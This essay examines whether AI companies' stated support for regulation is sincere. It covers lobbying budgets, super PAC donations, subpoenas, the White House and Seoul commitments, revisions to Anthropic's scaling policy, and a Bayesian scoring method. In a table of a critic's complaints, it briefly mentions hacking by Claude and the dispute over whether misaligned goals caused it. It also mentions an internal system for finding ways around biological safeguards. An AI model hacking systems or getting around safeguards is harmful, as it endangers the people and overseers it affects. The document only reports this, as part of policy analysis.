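OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers, and that both the law and its own public statements had since changed. This is a partial answer. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and about a much weaker model than the ones he wanted licensed, so it didn't contradict him directly. But someone who heard Altman ask the Senate for regulation would have wanted to know that his company had recently asked Europe for less. The public found out nine months after OpenAI sent the paper, and only because EU law gave a journalist the right to request it.

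### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has compared companies' climate statements with their lobbying since 2015. Its analysts collect evidence of a company's position on about a dozen policy questions, such as carbon taxes and renewable energy. They use sources such as the company's website, executives' speeches, replies to government consultations, and documents that governments have released.

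The analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support, using climate science and governments' proposals as benchmarks. They combine these scores into a company score from 0 to 100. They also score the trade associations the company belongs to, and use both results to give the company an overall grade from A+ to F. A separate figure measures how actively the company lobbies, to distinguish companies that say little from those that campaign hard.

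A simplified version shows how private lobbying can change the result. Take

score = 50 + 25 × (weighted average of the grades).

Suppose an AI developer's speeches in favor of audits earn +2 and its private comments on an audit bill earn −1. The developer would score 100 on its speeches alone. If the private comments count three times as much as the speeches, the weighted average is (2 − 3) / 4 = −0.25, and the score falls to about 44.

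Applying this to AI would be harder. Climate analysts can start from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but no body of similar standing says how strict AI law should be. The scorers could avoid this problem by using the company's own public position as the benchmark. A company that promised "a very strong federal standard" would then lose points for circulating a weak one. Lobbying against regulation would not lower the score of a company that openly opposed it. The scorers would still need the private documents, and in Washington they would have no right to see most of them.

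### What a company could publish

A developer could solve that problem itself by publishing:

- every draft, amendment and position paper it gives to officials, within 30 days
- its position on each major AI bill, including which version it supports and what changes it wants
- its trade associations, what it pays them, and where it disagrees with their lobbying
- its gifts to political nonprofits, with any conditions attached

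None of the six developers is known to publish all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their letters and consultation responses. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish lists of trade groups they belong to. These disclosures are useful, but a company that chooses which letters to publish can leave out the embarrassing ones. A commitment to publish every letter would be much better evidence, especially if the company let an outside auditor compare the published letters with its lobbyists' emails.

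Until a company does that, a legislator's aide can ask it for a complete list of the texts it has sent to other offices, then check the list with a few of those offices.

### Why large donations are weak evidence

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also asked Congress to regulate his industry. He backed a 2022 Senate bill that would have given much of the job to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which many crypto companies expected to be friendlier than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Critics in the industry complained that the bill would hurt decentralized exchanges, which competed with FTX.

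FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the largest political donors in the United States. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, prosecutors said he had used more than $100 million stolen from customers for political contributions. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Days after the collapse, a Vox journalist asked him whether his talk of wanting good regulation had been mostly PR. He agreed that it had, and added that regulators "make everything worse". He later said he hadn't meant the conversation to be public.

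A donation can't be a costly signal if the donor spends other people's money. But Bankman-Fried's donations would have been poor evidence of sincerity even if he had used his own money, because he could have been donating to make FTX more valuable. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in early 2022, so a law that raised its value by 1 percent would have added $320 million.

When an AI company makes a political donation, the recipient's goals are better evidence of the company's sincerity than the size of the gift, because they show whether it is paying for the policies it claims to want. A $20 million gift is small enough that a self-serving company would make it just to seem sincere, and a $100 million gift may be an investment.

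### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's spending on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First favors stronger safeguards. Two days after the vote, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

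That total leaves out spending on lobbying and issue advertising, and money not yet spent. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups by late September.

**Leading the Future and OpenAI.** The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

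Brockman's gifts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, and Brockman and Altman proposed limits on AI capability in November. Yet Brockman helped pay for a network that attacked the author of a state safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's chief strategist promotes a state-by-state approach, which he calls "reverse federalism", while the super PAC that OpenAI's president funds is trying to preempt the states.

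The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI's president may disagree with its strategist. Someone can also want strict federal limits and think that 50 different state laws would be a mess. But a self-serving company would gain from both efforts, with mild state laws helping it if the states kept their power and preemption helping it if they lost it. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by saying which of Leading the Future's goals it opposes.

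The network's finances are also hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

**Public First and Anthropic.** Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

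These gifts match what Anthropic says in public, and the company announced the July gift itself, although the nonprofit didn't have to name its donor. Anthropic also barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First Action had other uses for the money, such as the $15 million project it started in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

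But a gift restricted in this way can still free up other money for elections. If a group has $20 million for lobbying and $20 million for elections, and a donor gives it another $20 million for lobbying only, the group can move its original lobbying money to elections. An observer would need the group's full accounts and the terms of the February gift to know how much Anthropic's money helped candidates.

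Meta set up its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a group for California, to focus on state elections. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million to them. Meta has said openly that it wants to elect candidates who favor lighter rules on AI. Its spending therefore matches its public position better than Brockman's matches OpenAI's, though it doesn't suggest that Meta wants strict regulation.

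There is no comparable evidence of Google or Microsoft funding either AI network. Birhane and colleagues note that Musk gave about $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. He had so many possible reasons for giving that the donations are weak evidence of xAI's position on AI law.

Claims of electoral success also need checking. The crypto industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losers. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats. A donation to someone who is certain to win can do little to change the result, so it is most likely meant to earn the winner's gratitude.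 An observer can compare the candidates' votes on AI bills with the donor's stated position to see what the donor wants in return.

### What lobbying budgets reveal

OpenAI also nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's spending only for the third quarter, when Meta outspent every other large technology company.

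| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

A lobbying figure for xAI would be hard to interpret, because its owner, SpaceX, also lobbies about rockets and satellites. Figures for Google, Microsoft and Meta have the same problem, because those companies also lobby on antitrust, privacy and many other issues.

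Lobbying spending kept growing after June. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are a counterexample, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight.

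Lobbying totals can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year, which we would expect whether it was working harder to pass strong laws or to weaken them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, NBC News reported. Several had criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. One was Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home in August, when the bill was still before the legislature. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

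Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other rules. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

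OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable, because it could have mattered to the case if Musk had been secretly paying the groups that attacked OpenAI. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for a small group's private messages about SB 53, a pending safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand like this can discourage critics who can't afford lawyers. OpenAI also asked Encode for far more openness about the bill than it offered. It could have made its explanation more convincing by publishing its own communications with legislators about SB 53.

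### Anthropic's draft bill and its unseen work

Anthropic's lobbying also became public against its will, when its confidential draft of a federal bill leaked in October. Politico learned of the draft from three people who spoke anonymously. An Anthropic spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill.

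Mowshowitz objected that when a company circulates a bill, everyone takes the text to be what the company is asking for. On that reading, Anthropic was privately willing to accept a weaker law than its public statements suggested. Hashim thought the draft read as if the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

The argument resumed in December, when Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. Amodei answered on December 7 in a post of more than 2,200 words. The fullest account is a Chinese-language article, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

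Amodei said that Anthropic's actions had been consistent with its words, and that much of its work was not publicly visible. In 2024, he believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or was neutral. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter that proposed Anthropic's amendments, and called the governor.

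He wrote that in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future and worked for state laws. After SB 53 passed, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believed Anthropic had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. He said that for every opinion article he published, many similar efforts behind the scenes took as much of his time.

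If this account is accurate, it is better evidence than Anthropic's endorsements, because the company did the work when few people would give it credit. But Amodei described the work only after critics had attacked him, and he had every reason to present it favorably. Outsiders can confirm part of the account. Anthropic openly endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May, but so did OpenAI, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The bill's sponsors could say whether Anthropic's role was decisive, and legislators in the other five states could say which amendments Anthropic proposed and whether any of them weakened a bill.

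Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that the resulting federal draft was not even a first draft of a bill. He took responsibility for his team packaging the language as a complete bill and for the preemption section being too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports that he admitted he had not read the draft because, he said, it was never a serious attempt to pass a law.

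That explanation is plausible, and few executives would invent something so embarrassing. It makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately planned to weaken federal law. But it doesn't fit well with the October statement by Anthropic's spokesperson, who described the contents as policies that Congress should act on. The congressional offices could also have copied the text into a real bill whether or not Amodei had read it. An observer should judge a company by what its lobbyists deliver, because legislators can't know which documents the chief executive takes seriously.

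Some critics objected to his being involved at all. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, listed six steps that began with chief executives drafting the laws that regulate them and ended with harm to consumers. He thought AI was at about the third step. The worry is legitimate, but like the charge of regulatory capture, it applies to strict laws as much as to loose ones. Legislators need technical advice from developers, and they can limit the danger by publishing that advice and asking the developers' critics to respond.

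Amodei said he would lobby in person for strong safeguards in the coming months, both in the states and in Congress. He also said that for a real bill he would read every word twice, spend weeks talking to members of Congress, and probably release the text publicly. If Anthropic publishes its next proposal on the day it sends it to Congress, people will be able to compare what it proposes privately with what it says publicly without waiting for a leak.

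## Does the company keep its commitments when they become expensive?

AI developers have promised to do many things that no law required, such as letting outsiders test their models, guarding their models' weights, and pausing if a model becomes too dangerous. A company that has lost money by keeping such promises is more believable when it says it would accept a law that would cost it money.

A promise never costs a company more than breaking it would. Suppose a developer promises to pause for 60 days if its next model fails a safety test, and the model has a 10 percent chance of failing. Pausing alone would cost $1.6 billion, as in the earlier example, while breaking the promise would cost $100 million in embarrassment. A self-serving company would plan to break the promise, so making it has an expected cost of only $10 million. If being believed is worth $100 million, the company will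 make the promise.

Now suppose the company is instead asked to sign a contract to pay $2 billion if it doesn't pause. Pausing would cost less than paying the penalty, so signing costs a self-serving company an expected $160 million, and it refuses. A sincere company that values the protection a pause gives the public at $1 billion expects a net cost of only $60 million, so it signs.

Few promises come with a contract like that. An observer can estimate how firm an ordinary one is by asking:

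- **Who can change it?** If the company can, the promise costs at most the embarrassment of changing it.
- **How much notice must the company give?** A company that has to announce a change 90 days ahead stays bound while customers, critics and legislators respond.
- **Has keeping it cost anything yet?** A promise to pause is untested until a model fails.
- **What did the company do when it did?** Look for amendments made shortly beforehand as well as open violations, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first.

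### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later, but xAI did not.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

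| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53.3% |

The order of the top four means little, because each is only one indicator ahead of the next and the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments.

Companies did best where keeping the promise was cheap or profitable. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The average score for protecting model weights, which is expensive, was 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators on weights, while Meta and ten others met none. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

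But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about its security, so a low score may reflect silence rather than a broken promise. Some high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made neither. We also can't tell from the scores what a company would have done without the commitments.

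### The Seoul promises of 2024

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all six developers compared here, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Microsoft and Meta published theirs by the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by then, which applied to future models. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but took about six. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks by early 2026.

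Google met the deadline, but in August 2025 a group of British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. The company said it was honoring its commitments.

Publishing a framework is the easy part of the Seoul promises. There is no clear public case of a signatory abandoning a model because its risks exceeded a threshold, so the harder part is mostly untested.

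### What Anthropic's policy promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an unusually detailed example of how a company can revise an expensive promise. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of safeguards that more capable models would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

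The policy always allowed exceptions to its promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Few people outside the company seem to have noticed that the promise already depended on what competitors did.

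The policy became burdensome for Anthropic in May 2025, when the company activated its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers and tightened security, as it had promised, but it had relaxed the security standard shortly before meeting it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on May 14 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that this level of security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned, perhaps correctly, that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by having an employee steal it.

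The largest change came on February 24, 2026.

| | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Implied, unless competitors were also unsafe | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protecting future models' weights from governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
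| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Public safety goals | None in this form | A roadmap of goals that aren't binding |

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It promises to delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic promises to delay until its own argument is as strong. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused general releases in November.

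### How Anthropic defends the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results made a weak case for others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

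Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. I agree, but the rewrite also confirms that the old promise was less reliable than it seemed.

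Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Critics can reasonably object to the assurances that the policy was binding even if they accept every reason for the rewrite.

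Anthropic could drop a promise that only it had made and still sincerely support regulation, because a company that won't pause alone may still want a law that makes everyone pause. But a company that wants such a law should push hard for it, and in March 2026 Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Amodei's essays that autumn went further than those earlier efforts, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated in September did not.

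Anthropic can still change the policy easily. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The policy doesn't give the trust a veto over changes. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

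Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

### The first test of the new policy

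On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly the point at which AI makes two years of progress possible in one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models, and found no announcement outside the share-sale documents.

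The evaluator METR had already questioned how far Anthropic was from the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report said leading indicators pointed to a speedup of less than 2x. METR, which saw the complete report, calculated 1.97x from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold on July 8, so that it wouldn't count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much AI was contributing.

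If Anthropic meets the threshold, the policy commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and regular reports with outside review. The policy requires a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies, and Anthropic judges that for itself. Before the rewrite, if the company had met an easier threshold for automated research, it would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

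Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer threatened a pause, which supports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. But without that threat, crossing the threshold now has much smaller consequences for the company.

Anthropic has carried out some of the new promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that in October, about three months early, the company finished building a system that finds ways around its biological safeguards. Anthropic both set that goal and judged that it had met it. The expensive promises, on security and record-keeping, are more important to watch. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it had not loosened the policy after declaring the threshold met.

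### Changes at OpenAI and Google

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The cost of this promise was easy to estimate, and the promise didn't depend on what competitors did. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20 percent. If that is accurate, OpenAI broke the promise when keeping it became expensive.

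OpenAI also changed its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Those conditions make the escape clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

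Google has both loosened and extended its Frontier Safety Framework. In a February 2025 version, it said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. In September 2025, it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. By then, Google had also dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It defended that change by pointing to global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

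The record is too thin to trace comparable changes at Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. A legislator can test whether competition is the real reason by asking each company which of these safeguards it would accept as legal duties if the law also bound its competitors. A company that worries only about falling behind should be able to name several.

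### Calvin's list

The most direct argument about whether Anthropic makes sacrifices took place in October 2026, after the company responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill. On October 19, Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote that the response still didn't address the central issue, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He listed nine things that made him doubt the company, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list. For each item, an observer can ask what Anthropic would have had to give up to act differently.

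| Calvin's criticism | Cost of doing otherwise | Chosen or forced? | About regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a team to design its own chips | Probably large | Chosen | No |
| Deals for $500 billion in computing power | Very large | Chosen, under competitive pressure | No |
| Letting Claude lead 26 percent of AI development tasks | Large | Chosen, under competitive pressure | No |
| Spending heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | Large | Chosen, under competitive pressure | No |
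| Dropping the promise to pause | Possibly billions | Chosen, under competitive pressure | Indirectly |
| Writing a weaker safety framework to comply with the law | Probably small | Chosen | Yes |
| Telling Congress that hacking by Claude reflected a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals | Some embarrassment | Chosen | Yes |
| Saying "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on superintelligence | None | Chosen | Indirectly |
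| Circulating a draft bill that would override state laws | Small for the draft, larger if it became law | Chosen | Yes |

Amodei replied on October 21 that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. The company had already walked back the letter to Congress.

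The first four items do show that Anthropic is racing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's chip contracts at about $800 billion and reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Those contracts give Anthropic much more to lose from a strict limit on AI development, so its support for one would be better evidence of sincerity than before. Support for a loose limit would deserve more suspicion.

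The weaker framework, the letter and the draft bill are more troubling than the chip deals because they concern regulation directly and competitors didn't force Anthropic into any of them. Anthropic could have sent Congress a stronger draft without falling behind OpenAI.

### Amodei's list

Amodei answered by listing nine choices that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list.

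| Amodei's example | Was the cost real? | Chosen or forced? | About regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Yes politically, though compliance was cheap | Chosen | Yes |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Yes | Chosen, though its own policy required some | No |
| Holding back Mythos from February to June | Yes, but hard to measure | Possibly forced in part | No |
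| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Small | Chosen | Yes |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes, and potentially very large | The Pentagon forced a choice | No |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Probably small | Chosen | Yes, but mostly of other companies |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Yes, in lost sales | Chosen | No |
| Publishing detailed risk reports and system cards | Modest | Chosen, though the law now requires some | Indirectly |
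| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Probably very large | Chosen | No |

Most of the examples that involve regulation required little sacrifice, while the larger sacrifices were mostly unrelated to it. Export controls even help Anthropic by hampering its Chinese competitors, although the controls may also annoy Nvidia, which makes chips that Anthropic needs.

Anthropic's backing of SB 53 is the best evidence on the list that its support for regulation is sincere. The law cost Anthropic little, but Amodei says the company backed it when regulation was very unpopular and doing so was politically dangerous. The White House's AI adviser did attack the company soon afterward. This political harm didn't depend on whether the bill passed, so the discount for influence doesn't reduce it.

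Anthropic's biological safeguards have a drawback that customers can see. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. But a purely self-interested company would also not want its model to help someone build a bioweapon. Amodei thinks that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, though outsiders can't tell how much of that delay was voluntary.

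The stock gift was probably too large to be worthwhile just for the publicity, because five percent of a company worth more than $1 trillion is over $50 billion. How much Anthropic gave up depends on who controls the fund and what it may spend the money on. Even an unconditional gift would only be evidence of generosity, and a generous company can still oppose strict laws.

Some of these sacrifices also benefit the company. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He means this to push competitors to improve, and it may well work. But the practice also brings Anthropic valuable staff, so an observer should subtract that benefit when judging how much the company gave up.

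Amodei pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice on his list. Mowshowitz accepted that the choices were expensive and didn't regard any of them as a scheme, but he thinks circumstances forced several of them. He thinks the company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

I don't think one list can offset the other, though Amodei's comparison suggests it can. Turning away Chinese customers is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't strengthen a weak draft bill. A legislator who wants to know whether Anthropic will support a strict law should give the most weight to the few items on either list that concern laws.

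### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be the most expensive case of a developer keeping to a stated limit. In 2025 the company won a defense contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

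On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying it included similar protections. Anthropic sued and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal court granted an injunction in March, as Dubach notes. The injunction reduced the damage, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on getting one when it refused.

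The Pentagon had threatened the designation beforehand, so Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract. Anthropic also gained from its stand. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart within days, and the stand probably impressed many employees and potential recruits. But a self-serving company would have had to be very confident of those benefits to risk its business with the government and government contractors.

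Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week. Both decisions concerned limits it had set for itself, and it kept only one. Perhaps this is because losing government sales doesn't stop a company from building the best model, while a long pause might. If so, we can expect Anthropic to give up revenue for its principles more readily than its place at the frontier, and a strict law on AI development might require it to give up that place.

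The dispute is weaker evidence about Anthropic's support for regulation, because it concerned what one customer could do with one company's product. A company could refuse such a customer and still oppose every AI law, or set its own limits to keep legislators from setting them. Anthropic's stand would be better evidence if the company lobbied just as hard for a law barring every developer from selling AI for those two uses.

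## Weighing the signals together

A company can look sincere on one test and self-serving on another, as Anthropic did when it defied the Pentagon but dropped its promise to pause. Anyone judging a company overall has to combine such evidence without giving the latest news the most weight.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a sincere company is to take an action than a self-serving one. If 40 percent of sincere companies would back a particular delay and only 10 percent of self-serving ones would, backing it has a ratio of 4. An action with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against sincerity. No self-serving company would take an action that perfectly met Spence's condition, so its ratio would be infinite, but real actions fall short of that.

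To combine several pieces of evidence, the observer starts with the odds that the company is sincere and multiplies them by each ratio:

*odds afterward = odds beforehand × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …*

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that an imaginary developer is sincere, or odds of 1 to 3, and then learns four things about the developer. All the percentages here are invented.

| What the developer did | Sincere companies that would do it | Self-serving companies that would do it | Ratio | Chance of sincerity so far |
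|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a rule that matches its current practice | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Donated to a group that supports regulation | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Backed a rule that would delay its own models | 40% | 10% | 4 | 71% |
| Privately circulated a draft weaker than its public position | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 49% |

The four ratios multiply to 2.88. A third of that is 0.96, so the final odds are 0.96 to 1, a probability of about 49 percent. Without the private draft, the probability would have been about 71 percent, so the draft cancels about two-thirds of the increase from backing the delay.

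The weak draft doesn't rule out sincerity, because a sincere company might also circulate such a draft if it expected that nothing stronger could pass or if its staff wrote it carelessly.

### How far the answer depends on judgment

Nobody has measured how often sincere and self-serving companies do these things, so each ratio is a judgment. The ratio for backing a delay is especially uncertain. It should be close to 1 if the company leads the industry and would profit from making everyone wait, and well above 4 if the company is about to overtake the leader.

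| Ratio for backing the delay | Final chance of sincerity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 8 | 66% |

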